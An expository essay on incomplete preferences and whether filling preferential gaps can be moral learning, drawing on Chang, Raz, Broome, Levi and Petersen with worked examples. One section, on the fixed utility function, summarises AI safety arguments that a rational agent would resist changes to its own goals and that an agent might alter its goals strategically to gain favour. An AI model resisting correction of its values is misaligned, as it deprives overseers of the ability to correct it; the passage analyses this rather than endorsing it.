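# Incomplete preferences as room for moral learning

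## What incomplete preferences are, and why filling them in might be learning

In decision theory, an agent (a person, committee or machine) has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Standard theories of rational choice assume that rational agents have complete preferences, but hard choices in ordinary life suggest otherwise. A person deciding between two careers may know a great deal about both and still not prefer either, without feeling that they are equally good.

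People often rank such options later, after deliberating, experiencing one of them, or committing to it. Where the options differ morally, the new ranking may be moral learning, which means the person reached it by responding to reasons for it and could have got it wrong. It may also be an arbitrary pick, or value drift, which is a change in someone's values that did not come from reasons for the change. These can look alike from outside, since in every case a person who had no ranking now has one. Incomplete preferences are still a natural place to look for moral learning, because filling them in can add to a person's values without replacing any.

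### Preference, indifference and gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006, revised 2022) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning an agent's evaluation of one item against another. Formal work usually starts from the relation "at least as good as", written ≽. If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y). If both hold, the agent is indifferent between X and Y (X ~ Y). If neither holds, X and Y are unranked, and there is a preferential gap between them. Preferences are complete when they have no gaps.

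Bayesian decision theory and much of economics assume that preferences are complete, but people often don't need complete preferences in everyday life. In the encyclopedia's example, a person must choose one of five objects and knows that she prefers A to all the others. She doesn't need to decide how B, C, D and E compare.

Indifference and a gap are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent prefers neither option, but they differ in how they respond to small changes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book that defends the axioms of standard utility theory, calls an option a "sweetening" of X if it is just like X except that it is certainly better in some respect the agent cares about, and a "souring" if it is certainly worse in such a respect. If an agent is indifferent between two options, adding a penny to one should make the agent prefer it. If there is a gap, the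 agent still has no preference after at least some sweetenings and sourings. Without a difference of this kind, *Money-Pump Arguments* points out, one could replace every indifference in a perfectly orthodox agent with a gap without making the agent more open to exploitation, and completeness would have no practical content.

This gives a test. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) retells it. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better than the other. Suppose the two are equally good. If the law career then paid a few hundred pounds more a year, it would be better than before, and so it should be better than the clarinet career. But hardly anyone torn between the two would find that the pay rise settled the matter, so the two careers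 can't have been equally good.

The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument. If A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but still not better than B, then A and B are not equal either. An argument of the same form about preferences predates this one about value. According to the encyclopedia, there is a hint of it in Leonard Savage's work in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce gave a full version in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa.

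The small-improvement test shows that a person has a gap when it is applied to her preferences. Applied to the careers themselves, it is meant to show that neither is better and that they are not equal. Some philosophers reply that it is merely vague which is better, and Chang replies that the careers are "on a par", a further way of being comparable. A person may have a gap between two options even when one really is better. If moral learning ever fills gaps, it could do so most simply when she learns which option is better.

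A missing ranking also isn't always a gap. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. It likens this to a pocket calculator, which computes sums on demand instead of storing the sum of every pair of numbers. Similarly, someone who has never compared two films may already have a preference between them. On this account, she has a gap only if she would still have no ranking after comparing them.

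### A gap as a set of utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each option. Of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal, so a single function cannot represent a gap in an agent's preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a short list of axioms, including completeness, chooses as if maximising the expected value of one such function. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory that drops completeness. He thought completeness was too strong an assumption to describe economic behaviour, and hard to accept even as an ideal. One of his theorems was false as first stated. In a correction two years later, he showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if one strengthens another of the assumptions.

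Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, developed what is now the usual way to represent incomplete preferences. They kept the other standard axioms and replaced the single utility function with a set of them. They proved that such a set exists whenever the possible prizes form a compact metric space (a technical condition that any finite list of prizes meets), and that it is unique in a well-defined sense. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes the result as a unanimity rule. The agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when every function in the set scores X at least as high as Y. If one function scores X higher and another scores Y higher, the agent's preferences have a gap between X and Y.

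A small example, with made-up scores, shows how this works. Suppose that the person choosing a career cares about income and about artistic satisfaction, and scores each career on both, in that order:

- A, the law career: (8, 2)
- B, the clarinet career: (2, 8)
- A+, the law career with a small pay rise: (8.5, 2)

To get an overall value, she needs a weight *w* on income, which leaves 1 − *w* for artistic satisfaction. She has no exact weight, but she regards any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as reasonable and any outside that range as wrong. Each weight in the range gives one utility function, in which A is worth 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 + 6*w*, B is worth 8 − 6*w*, and A+ is worth 2 + 6.5*w*.

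| Weight on income | A (law) | B (clarinet) | A+ (law with pay rise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.25 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.575 |
| 0.60 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.9 |

At a weight of 0.4 the clarinet beats law by 1.2, and at 0.6 law beats the clarinet by 1.2. The functions rank A and B differently, so she has no ranking between them. The pay rise makes A+ better than A at every weight in the range, so she prefers A+ to A. But the clarinet still beats A+ at 0.4, by 5.6 to 4.6, and loses to it at 0.6, so A+ and B are also unranked, as in the small-improvement test. A large enough pay rise would make her prefer law. Once law's income score reaches 11, it does at least as well as the clarinet even at a weight of 0.4.

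Her range of weights need not express doubt about some true weight. Her preferences have a gap because she does not average the weights. If she treated them as equally likely guesses and used their average, 0.5, law and the clarinet would come out equal, and the pay rise would lead her to choose law, as it would for someone who was indifferent.

Suppose she thinks further and concludes that income deserves a weight between 0.55 and 0.6. Throughout this narrower range, A is worth at least 5.3 and B at most 4.7, so she now prefers A to B without giving up any preference she held before. If she had instead settled on a weight between 0.4 and 0.45, B would have been worth at least 5.3 and A at most 4.7, and she would have preferred B, also without giving up any earlier preference.

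### Completions, and what an agent with gaps may choose

A completion is a ranking that keeps every preference the agent already has and fills all its gaps. A partial completion fills only some of them. Among the three careers, the agent's only preference is for A+ over A. Every completion must therefore rank A+ above A, but B can go above both, level with A+, between the two, level with A, or below both. That makes five completions, each corresponding to some weight in the original range.

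With finitely many options and transitive preferences, at least one completion always exists. We can build one by taking an option to which the agent prefers nothing else, putting it at the top with anything the agent finds equally good, and repeating with what remains. Mathematicians have worked more on completions with further good properties. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) surveys work on when an incomplete preference extends to a continuous one, and studies completions that are convex, meaning roughly that a blend of two options never ranks below both of them. Such conditions can rule out some completions, but they concern the shape of a ranking, and a ranking that favours the clarinet and its mirror image can both be continuous and convex.

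An agent with gaps also needs a rule for acting in the meantime, because it may have no option that is at least as good as all the rest. The usual rule is maximality, which lets the agent choose any option unless it strictly prefers another available one. Gustafsson states this as the "Maximization Rule" at the start of his book. If the person is offered A and B, she may choose either. If she is offered all three careers, she may choose A+ or B but not A, because she prefers A+ to A. The rule permits more than one choice without treating the permitted options as equals. Critics have attacked it because it can permit each trade in a sequence that leaves the agent worse off than when it began (a "money pump").

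If an agent completes its preferences and then chooses the top option in the completed ranking, maximality already allowed that choice. This matters for learning because, in any single choice, filling the gaps leads the agent only to options it was already free to take. Maximality rules out an option only when the agent strictly prefers another available one. Completion keeps every strict preference, so an option ruled out before would still rank below another afterward, and the agent would not choose it.

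### The puzzle of the fixed utility function

An agent with complete preferences and a utility function that never changes can still learn facts about how to get what it values. If it values its health and finds out that its favourite mushroom is poisonous, it will stop eating the mushroom and its ranking of meals will change, but its ranking of health against illness will stay the same.

Suppose, though, that the agent could rewrite its utility function. It now assigns 10 to A and 4 to B, but after the rewrite it would prefer B. Its future self would then pick B whenever it had the choice, and each pick would lose 6 units by the agent's present function. The agent would therefore count the change as a loss, however wise the new ranking might be. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of research on the safety of advanced AI, this argument goes back at least to Jürgen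 Schmidhuber in 2007 and Steve Omohundro in 2008, who had in mind machines able to edit their own code. Everitt, Filan and colleagues made the argument precise in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They concluded that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent, when valuing its options, anticipates what a modification would lead to and judges that future by its current utility function.

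The formal result behind the argument depends on three assumptions, listed in the *AGI Safety Literature Review*: the agent evaluates future scenarios by its current function, it can predict how a modification would affect its later conduct, and the function does not itself endorse being modified. Some common kinds of learning machine violate at least one of these. Even an agent that meets the first two can have a motive to change. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an agent that alters its goals because others can see the alteration and will treat it better, as a notorious cheat might set out to become someone who really cares about honesty. But the agent still uses its old function to decide on the change, so the change serves its old goals and is hardly a moral insight.

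*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* raises a deeper objection. It argues that an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to that goal, so rationality about means does not forbid the agent from abandoning what it values. That seems a fair correction to the claim that a rational agent *must* preserve its goals, but it doesn't solve the puzzle about learning. An agent that is free to reverse its ranking still has no values that would make the reversal an improvement, so it would find a reversal caused by a moral discovery as unwelcome as one caused by a blow to the head.

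Filling a gap in one's preferences avoids this problem. Suppose a person narrows her weight on income to between 0.55 and 0.6 and goes into law. By the weights she used to accept, this choice loses her 1.2 at a weight of 0.4 and gains her 1.2 at 0.6. Her old preferences ranked one option above another only if it was better at every weight she accepted. Law was better at some and worse at others, so the new ranking is no loss by her old preferences. She has added a value judgement without contradicting any she already held.

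By the same sums, if she had settled on a weight between 0.4 and 0.45 and taken up the clarinet, she would have gained 1.2 by the weight of 0.4 and lost 1.2 by the weight of 0.6. Neither way of filling the gap is worse by her old preferences, so neither is better. Those preferences contain no standard by which law could be the right answer and the clarinet a mistake. If learning requires that one could have got it wrong, the standard has to come from somewhere else.

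Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, argues that this is a general problem about final values, the things one values for their own sake. If cosmic rays or a dull hammer happened to improve someone's brain by rearranging it, nobody would say that the person had learned anything. Learning involves adjusting something in response to a measure of error, which presupposes a standard. But if one adjusts a supposedly final value to meet a further standard, that standard was the final value all along, and the value being adjusted was only a means to it. Petersen traces arguments like this back to Aristotle and David Hume.

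Petersen's own answer is that final values are often vague, and that one can learn a vague value by making it more specific. Ebenezer Scrooge, in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, seems to replace his goal of hoarding wealth with one of spreading good cheer. One could also say that he wanted happiness all along and had been badly wrong about what it consisted of. Petersen is willing to call the change learning under either description.

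His other example is Howard Raiffa, the decision theorist whom Luce credited with the small-improvement argument. Raiffa once had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. As the story goes, a colleague told him to apply his own theories, and he answered, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." Petersen imagines scores for research, comfort and culture, with Harvard at 7, 8 and 4 and Columbia at 5, 6 and 9. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. If they are 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. The choice depends on the weights, as it does for the lawyer and the clarinettist. Raiffa later said that he and his wife did in fact score and weigh ten objectives. They then committed themselves to the result in every way except formally, and waited a week to see how they slept.

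Petersen denies that such weights are arbitrary. He argues that people fret over these choices because they think one combination would be better for them and do not know which. The fretting is good evidence that people believe this while they deliberate, but much weaker evidence that they are right, since a person might fret just as hard over a question that has no answer. Petersen proposes that people settle the weights by looking for the best overall fit among their beliefs and aims, any of which can be revised. This supplies a standard beyond the preferences already in place, but several sets of weights that rank the options differently might all meet it.

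### Three kinds of incompleteness

How serious this difficulty is depends on why the preference is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incompleteness by how many ways one could resolve it.

Some incompleteness is uniquely resolvable, meaning there is exactly one way to fill the gap. The natural cause is a lack of knowledge or reflection. The person has a complete preference that she could discover by observation, introspection or inference. The career-chooser would be in this position if she already had a weight of, say, 0.57 but had not yet worked it out. She could then certainly learn something, and she could get it wrong. On the dispositional view of preference, she never had a gap, because her preference was complete before she worked it out. What she learns is primarily a fact about herself. A man who discovers by honest introspection that he would rather let a stranger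 suffer than miss his train has learned what he prefers, but he has not improved morally.

Other incompleteness is multiply resolvable, meaning that several completions are open and it is undetermined which one will result when the person extends her preferences to the new pair. For example, any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would fit her existing preferences. Learning is hardest to distinguish from drift in these cases. Her existing preferences don't make any one completion correct, but there may be moral reasons that do, which she has not yet noticed and could come to appreciate through deliberation or experience. Some philosophers also think that she can create a reason by committing herself to one option. If neither is so, she can only pick arbitrarily, and the reasons she gives afterwards will not explain her choice.

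Incompleteness may also be irresolvable. The encyclopedia suggests that this happens when options have different advantages that people cannot compare on a common scale. Someone may be unable to say whether she would prefer the death of two acquaintances or the death of one friend, or the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. In such a case no weight exists for her to find, and no amount of thought will narrow the range. If she still announces a ranking, she has made a mistake or her values have changed. She can learn that the options have no ranking, but learning this would not fill the gap. Moral philosophers usually discuss such cases as moral dilemmas.

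The small-improvement test does not distinguish these kinds. A person with an undiscovered weight of 0.57, a person for whom several weights would do, and a person for whom there is no weight to find may all remain undecided after the same pay rise, and each may be unable to say which of the three she is.

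## A student torn between his mother and the war: discovering a ranking or making one

Jean-Paul Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946) gives a classic example of a hard choice. One of Sartre's students in wartime France could try to escape to Britain and join the Free French Forces, or stay at home with his mother, who badly needed him and had already lost a son to the war. On Ruth Chang's reading in *Hard Choices* (2017), Sartre thought that no reasons or values existed before the choice, so nothing could guide the student. Most philosophers who have since discussed the example disagree. They think that his mother's need and the liberation of France were both real reasons, but they differ over how the two compare.

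Suppose the student deliberates for some weeks and ends up preferring to stay. At first he preferred neither course, and a slightly safer route to Britain would not have made him prefer to go, so he had a preferential gap. Whether he has learned anything depends on why he had the gap. Perhaps one course was better all along and he didn't know which, or perhaps nobody could compare them, it was vague which was better, or they were "on a par".

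### If one course was better all along

Epistemicists hold that hard choices are hard because people are ignorant. On their view, one course is better or the two are exactly equal, but the student cannot tell which. In her *Introduction* to an earlier collection of essays on the subject, Chang credits the philosopher Donald Regan with a tenacious defence of the view that one of these relations always holds.

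The main argument for epistemicism is that such choices are complicated and people have limited minds. The student has to estimate his chances of reaching Britain, what he would achieve there and how his mother would manage without him, and judge how much each matters. He could easily fail to find the answer even if there is one.

Chang objects that people face hard choices even when they could hardly be ignorant of how the options compare. Someone who tries a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie may find that neither tastes better to her, and may still find this after whipped cream makes the pie taste better than it did. So the sorbet and the plain pie did not taste equally good to her, and nobody is in a better position than she is to say which tastes better to her. The same could be true of a choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches.

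The student has no such authority over whether he ought to leave his mother. Chang argues that people in cases like his need only "practical certainty", not knowledge. Practical certainty is enough confidence to act on, given what is at stake. A person can be practically certain that she turned off the kitchen lights, but she would need to be much surer that she hadn't left her baby in a hot car. Chang thinks that in some hard choices, people can be practically certain that neither option is better and that the two are not equal. But the student would need a great deal of confidence by this standard, because lives are at stake. His gap might still come from ignorance, even though the sorbet example shows that not every gap does.

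If staying with his mother was already the better choice, the student's later preference for it may be a discovery, since he could have got the answer wrong. He has learned something if he came to prefer staying because of whatever makes it better. If he came to prefer it because the crossing frightened him, he has the right ranking but has not learned it.

### If nobody can compare them

Joseph Raz, whose example of the lawyer and the clarinettist introduced the small-improvement test, concludes from such cases that the options are incomparable. *Value Incommensurability* (2022), a collection edited by Henrik Andersson and Anders Herlitz, sets out his further argument that some relationships partly consist in refusing to make certain comparisons. On this view, a person who would consider exchanging time with a spouse for money has misunderstood what a marriage is. One could say something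 similar about a son who put a price on his mother's company. But the argument works better against trading such things than against comparing them, since a son may refuse to consider an offer he knows is bad.

Raz's view leads to a picture of action in which reasons normally rule out some options and leave several that are "rationally eligible", and the will then chooses among these, as Luke Elson explains in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* (2022). Only people's desires could rank nearly all the remaining options, and Raz denies that desires are reasons. The student's reasons may rule out a crossing that would almost certainly kill him, but they allow him to stay or to leave by a reasonable route.

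Chang doubts that this can explain how anyone rationally concludes that one option is better supported. Raz imagines a person choosing between a pear and a banana that are incomparable, and says that wanting the pear makes it rational to choose it. Chang replies that if the want already mattered to the original comparison, Raz is counting it twice. If it did not, the person has switched to a different question, in which wants matter, and has not chosen rationally between incomparable things. Similarly, if the student asks which course he wants more, any answer he finds might not settle which he ought to take.

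Raz could reply that a choice is rational as long as there is a reason for it and no stronger reason against it. This is close to the rule of maximality, which Chang thinks applies only if the options have been compared. If they are incomparable, "not worse" means only that there was no verdict, and the person is "plumping", or choosing arbitrarily, without the guidance of reason. She thinks people choose careers and spouses as rational agents, so incomparability does not fit these cases. Raz would not accept this description of them, and the dispute is about whether a rational choice requires comparing the options.

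If Raz is right, the student makes a bare choice, which need not give him a preference. Elson reports that he himself often picks an option because he has to, without coming to want it more, and can see afterwards that the other would have suited his wants just as well. If the student grows to prefer staying, habit or affection may explain the change, but he did not find a reason that made staying better.

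### If it is vague which is better

The philosopher John Broome argues, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, that the student's case is one of vagueness. He compares a single option of staying with many versions of leaving. In the best version, the journey is easy and the student will probably do a lot for France, so leaving is better. In the worst, the journey is very dangerous and will probably fail, so staying is better. In some versions between these, neither staying nor leaving is definitely better.

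Broome compares this with asking whether various reds and purples are redder than a reddish orange. Some definitely are, some definitely are not, and for those in between it is vague. Philosophers call the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise its sharpenings, and Broome counts a statement as definitely true if it is true on all of them. On some sharpenings of "better", the student would do better to stay, and on others, to leave. The career-chooser's range of weights had the same structure.

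Broome once relied on a general principle to show that all such cases are vague. Under this principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y isn't better than X, then Y is definitely better. Elson found a counterexample. For his holidays he prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and has no other preferences about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so the principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland. But France could be definitely better only if it were definitely large. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, and gives more weight to an argument about what happens if the student changes his mind.

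On Monday, the student can stay or can leave by a fairly safe route, and he stays. By Tuesday the safe route has closed, and he leaves by a more dangerous one. Both routes are in the middle range, so neither choice looks wrong by itself, but he ends up on a worse journey than he could have had. If neither course was definitely better or worse than the other because of some relation other than vagueness, Broome finds it hard to say what the student did wrong. Vagueness gives an answer:

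- On some sharpenings, the safe journey is better than staying, so he chose wrongly on Monday.
- On all the others, staying is at least as good as the safe journey. It is therefore better than the dangerous one, so he chose wrongly on Tuesday.

He made a mistake on every sharpening, so he definitely made one, even if there is no fact about which day he made it.

Chang raises the main objection in the same collection. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, people can settle the question by stipulating that he is. But if the student stipulates that staying is better, it is still an open question whether it is, which Chang calls a "resolutional remainder". Some defenders of vagueness attribute this remainder to unease about an important decision. Chang answers that the same kind of question stays open when a teacher stipulates that one child's finger painting is more beautiful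 than another's, although almost nothing depends on it.

Chang also denies that the student must have made a mistake by Tuesday. People change direction in life, sometimes losing something by it, and she thinks hard choices are where they may rationally do so. The vagueness view implies that the student made an error, which Broome sees as a point in its favour and Chang as an objection. Readers with no firm view about whether the student erred will find little here to help them choose between the two positions.

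If Broome is right, the student's later preference makes a vague standard more precise. This fits Petersen's suggestion that people can learn a vague value by making it more specific. But if it was indeterminate whether staying was better, the student would have made no mistake by making the standard precise in the other direction. He could go wrong only in cases where one option was definitely better, for instance by ranking a hopeless crossing above staying at home.

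### If they are on a par

Chang thinks the student's options are comparable, even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She analyses comparisons by asking whether the difference in value between two things favours one of them, and whether it has any size.

| How A compares with B | Does the difference favour one? | Does it have any size? |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | Yes, A | Yes |
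| A is worse | Yes, B | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

Two things are on a par when they differ greatly in quality but are, in Chang's phrase, "in the same neighborhood" overall. Sorbet and pie give very different pleasures, but neither is far more pleasant than the other. A thimbleful of sorbet and a large slice of pie are not on a par, because the pie is better.

Chang's main argument that such options are comparable relies on small changes. In the student's case, it starts with a version of leaving so hopeless that staying is plainly better, which makes the two comparable. We then improve leaving slightly, in one respect at a time. Chang holds that a change this small cannot make comparable options incomparable, so the two must still be comparable once we reach a version of leaving that is neither better than staying, nor worse, nor equally good. Some fourth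 relation must then hold between them.

Andersson objects that large differences are made up of small ones, so anyone who says that no small step brings incomparability has already assumed that the options are comparable. Chang replies in her chapter that she makes the claim only about certain cases, which she asks readers to consider for themselves. This reply is weak against someone who looks at the student's case and judges his two duties incomparable. Arguments by small steps also mislead people when the words are vague, as in the puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, so Broome need not accept the conclusion either.

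If the student is right that his reasons for staying with his mother and for going to war are on a par, studying them further will not give him grounds to rank staying higher. Chang thinks he needs a new reason for that, and that he can create one by making a commitment.

### How a commitment is supposed to create a reason

*Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (Chang 2013) begins with personal relationships. Harry is in hospital with a full bedpan, and no nurses are around. A woman who is seeing him casually may think this is the nurses' problem. If she has committed herself to him, she may see it as a reason to empty the bedpan herself. Chang asks what a commitment could be if it explains this change.

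Her commitment to Harry cannot be a belief that he is especially valuable, because other people could share that belief, on the same evidence, without being committed to him. It cannot be an intention to help him, because intending to do something does not give a person a reason to do it. A policy of treating his needs as reasons comes closer. But if his needs are not reasons for her, she is only pretending that they are, and if they are reasons for her, the policy does not explain why.

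Chang concludes that a commitment is an act of will. The woman wills Harry's needs to be reasons for her. Chang likens this to giving a word a meaning. A teacher who wants a word for papers that are clear, interesting and insightful can stipulate that "glig" means this, and from then on it has that meaning when she uses it. A commitment need not be deliberate. People sometimes discover that they committed themselves long ago, much as they may discover that they have been angry with a friend.

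A promise, unlike a commitment, needs someone else to receive it. It gives one a reason by triggering a principle that already exists, just as punching someone on the nose gives one a reason to make amends. On Chang's account, the reason a commitment gives comes from the will itself. She argues that it could not come from an existing principle, because such a principle would give people a reason they cannot create on the condition that they try to create it, and a clear-headed agent could not follow it.

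Chang calls her view hybrid voluntarism because it allows for two sources of reasons. "Will-based" reasons depend on the will, while "given" reasons, such as the student's mother's need, do not. In *Hard Choices*, she says that people can create will-based reasons when their given reasons are on a par. If the student commits himself to meeting his mother's need, he gains a will-based reason to stay in addition to the given one. Together, these may give him most reason to stay. If they do, the offer of a dangerous crossing on Tuesday no longer leaves him with an open choice, because his commitment still gives him a reason to stay.

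This may look like the double counting that Chang accuses Raz of, since the mother's need now counts twice. Chang answers that one fact can be two reasons if it gets its force from two sources. Her answer depends on whether the will really is a source.

The student might stay because it is easier, or because his family expects it, without committing himself to any feature of staying. Chang calls this drifting, and writes that "law schools are populated with drifters". A drifter still chooses intentionally and for existing reasons, and since those reasons are on a par, he does nothing irrational. But he has created no new reason to stay, though from the outside he may look exactly like a student who has committed himself.

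### Whether anyone can make a reason at will

Chang acknowledges that few philosophers have defended the view that the will can be a source of reasons. Elson explains what is odd about it by comparing it with promising. Someone who promises a friend £10 gains a reason to pay, but only because the promise is a new fact. When Chang's student commits himself, the only new fact is that he has willed something, yet this is supposed to change how much the existing facts about his mother and the war count.

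One worry about the power to create reasons by willing is that people could use it to give themselves reasons for murder. Chang replies that the will can add reasons only when a person's given reasons are on a par, so someone whose given reasons forbid murder cannot make it justified by willing. Elson accepts that this answers the worry about murder, but points out that it does little to persuade anyone who doubts that people can create reasons by willing at all.

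Chang offers an argument from freedom. In her chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, she describes an "Easy World" in which one option is always at least as good as the other and everyone can see which. Reasons there would settle every choice of career or marriage, or leave it to a coin toss, and a rational agent would only have to follow them. Chang thinks our own lives leave room for people to decide for themselves what they have most reason to do. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), she adds that this would explain why some people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or to scuba dive. But Raz also leaves the student free to choose between eligible options, without letting him create reasons. Chang's argument shows why people might want the power to create reasons more than it shows that they have it. She also cites studies in which people's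 brains behaved differently when they followed external reasons than when they chose by some internal state, but this is evidence that people choose in two ways, not that reasons have two sources.

Elson's main target is another argument in the 2009 paper. People often continue to deliberate after deciding that neither option is better and that the two are not equal, and this seems rational. If their reasons have run out, it is hard to see what they could be doing except creating new ones. Elson replies that people also continue to deliberate when they think one option is best. He once found what seemed to be the best travel insurance and kept searching, partly to make sure and partly for reassurance. And sometimes it is irrational to continue even when neither option is better, as when choosing between a slightly riper bunch of bananas and a slightly bigger one. He argues that whether to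 continue depends on whether more thought is worth the time and effort.

Chang had anticipated part of this reply. She argued that a person can be practically certain that her reasons have run out, and that it would then be irrational to act as if some remained. Elson answers that a person can keep deliberating without acting as if some remained. He imagines a prisoner who is certain which of two ways of dealing with a guard is better but has to wait an hour to try it. The prisoner may sensibly spend the hour going over the plan again. The student could likewise have many ordinary reasons to keep thinking about his mother. This seems enough to defeat the argument from deliberation, but it does not show that he cannot create a reason.

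Elson thinks vagueness can explain what Chang and Raz want to explain, without giving the will a special role. It is often indeterminate what a person has most reason to do, and people may then choose any option that is best on some way of making "most reason" precise. He also explores the view that all reasons depend on desires. A person could then change his reasons by changing his desires, though only by ordinary and unreliable means such as hypnosis or reflection. If it is indeterminate whether the student has more reason to stay or to leave, he may visit a therapist who will strengthen his wish to stay, or another who will strengthen his wish to leave. Either treatment would give him a definite reason for what he then did. On this view, a person can acquire a reason for his new ranking through a process that did not respond to any reason for it.

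*Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint* raises another objection. It accepts commitments but argues that Chang cannot reconcile their force with the claim that they are acts of will. It proposes instead that people who commit themselves hold themselves accountable. The student's case shows the difficulty, because Chang allows him to withdraw his commitment at any moment. Chang replies that withdrawing can still have bad consequences. His mother may have come to rely on him, and he would owe her something if he left. But a debt of this kind is a given reason. If he had committed himself in private and nobody had relied on it, he could leave with few consequences, and Chang accepts this result for people who commit themselves to film stars they have never met.

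### Whether a commitment can be mistaken

On Chang's account, the student can go wrong in several ways. He may think his given reasons are on a par when in fact his mother could manage well without him and France badly needs him. In that case, no act of will would give him most reason to stay. He may also will something to be a reason when it could not count in favour of what he does. Chang's example is a person who tries to make the colour of her shoes a reason to give Harry a kidney. Failing to commit can also be a mistake, and Chang suggests this may be true of a father who does not commit himself to his child.

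If his given reasons really are on a par, though, he would make no mistake by committing himself to either his mother or the Free French. This makes the commitment his own, but it also means that he could not have got it wrong in the sense that learning requires. He can learn that his reasons are on a par, and he may learn from living with his mother that he can no longer put himself behind her needs. But moving from no ranking to a preference for staying is not learning, because he creates the reason for that preference and so cannot have reached it by responding to that reason.

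Chang holds that will-based reasons are private, meaning that a person's will can create them only for that person, so the student's new reason doesn't apply to anyone else. If he had discovered that a son in his position ought to stay, he could have advised a friend facing the same choice to stay too. But if he has only committed himself to staying, and the friend commits himself to the Free French, neither has grounds to tell the other he is wrong.

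## Isaac Levi's office manager: choosing first and settling the value conflict by inquiry

On Chang's account, the student and his friend have little left to argue about once each has committed himself. The American philosopher Isaac Levi thought that people with conflicting values could leave the conflict open, act anyway if they had to, and keep looking for reasons to settle it. He developed this view in *Hard Choices* (1986), a book that shares its title with Chang's paper.

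One of Levi's examples is an office manager who has to hire a secretary and cares about two skills. Suppose the skills are typing and shorthand, one applicant is better at typing and another at shorthand, and the manager has no view about how to trade one skill against the other. She has to hire somebody by Friday. Levi denied that people in her position always have a complete ranking, or that they must find one before they can choose rationally.

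### Rankings the manager has not ruled out

A value commitment, in Levi's sense, is a constraint on how a person may rank her options. Chang uses "commitment" differently, to mean an act of will that creates a reason. Levi's value commitments include moral principles, professional obligations, political loyalties and aesthetic values, and a single one rarely settles a whole ranking. In Levi's *Hard Choices*, Jones owes Smith money and accepts that he ought to repay his debts. He must therefore rank paying in cash and paying by check both above not paying. His commitment does not rank cash against check, and Levi adds that this does not make them equal.

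A person's value structure is the set of rankings that her commitments leave open. An option is admissible if it comes first in at least one of these rankings. In the chapter *Choice and Foreknowledge* (1986), Levi sketches a rule that a rational agent chooses only admissible options.

If the manager is committed to ranking applicants by typing and also to ranking them by shorthand, no ranking can satisfy both commitments when the tests give different results. Levi advises her to suspend judgement about which commitment applies and to use a value structure that reflects the conflict, treating both rankings as permissible until she has a reason to rule one out.

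A person can be unable to rank her options even when her values don't conflict. Another chapter, *Uncertainty as a Source of Conflict* (1986), describes a physician who believes that abortion is wrong except to save the mother from death or serious physical harm, and who does not know whether this mother is in danger. That medical fact would settle what the physician should do. The manager already knows how well each applicant types and writes shorthand, so more test results would not help her.

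### Why the rule excludes a compromise

Suppose a third applicant is an all-rounder. On made-up scores for typing and shorthand, the typist gets (10, 0), the shorthand writer (0, 10) and the all-rounder (4, 4). The manager permits every weight *w* on typing from 0 to 1, with the remaining 1 − *w* on shorthand. The typist is then worth 10*w*, the shorthand writer 10 − 10*w*, and the all-rounder 4 at any weight.

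| Weight on typing | Typist | Shorthand writer | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Neither specialist beats the all-rounder at every weight, since the all-rounder does better than the typist when typing has a weight of 0.3, and better than the shorthand writer when it has a weight of 0.7. Maximality therefore lets the manager hire the all-rounder. But at every weight, at least one specialist scores 5 or more, which is higher than the all-rounder's score. No permitted ranking puts the all-rounder first, so Levi's rule excludes her.

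Levi's rule is stricter than maximality. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of such rules, notes that maximality allows every option that Levi's rule allows. This is because an option that comes first on at least one permitted ranking cannot lose to the same rival on every permitted ranking.

Levi (2006) defends the stricter rule in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* with an example about two leaders, George and Tony, who must agree on a policy for the Iraq War. George most wants to stay the course and least wants to "cut and run". Tony's order is the reverse, and both put a phased withdrawal in the middle. Each man's favourite scores 1 and his least favourite 0. If both score the phased withdrawal below 0.5, Levi calls it "second worst" and says they may not choose it. If both score it at 0.5 or above, it is "second best" and they may. On this scale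 the all-rounder scores 0.4, which makes her second worst. If she had 6 for each skill instead of 4, she would beat both specialists by 6 to 5 at a weight of 0.5, and the manager could hire her.

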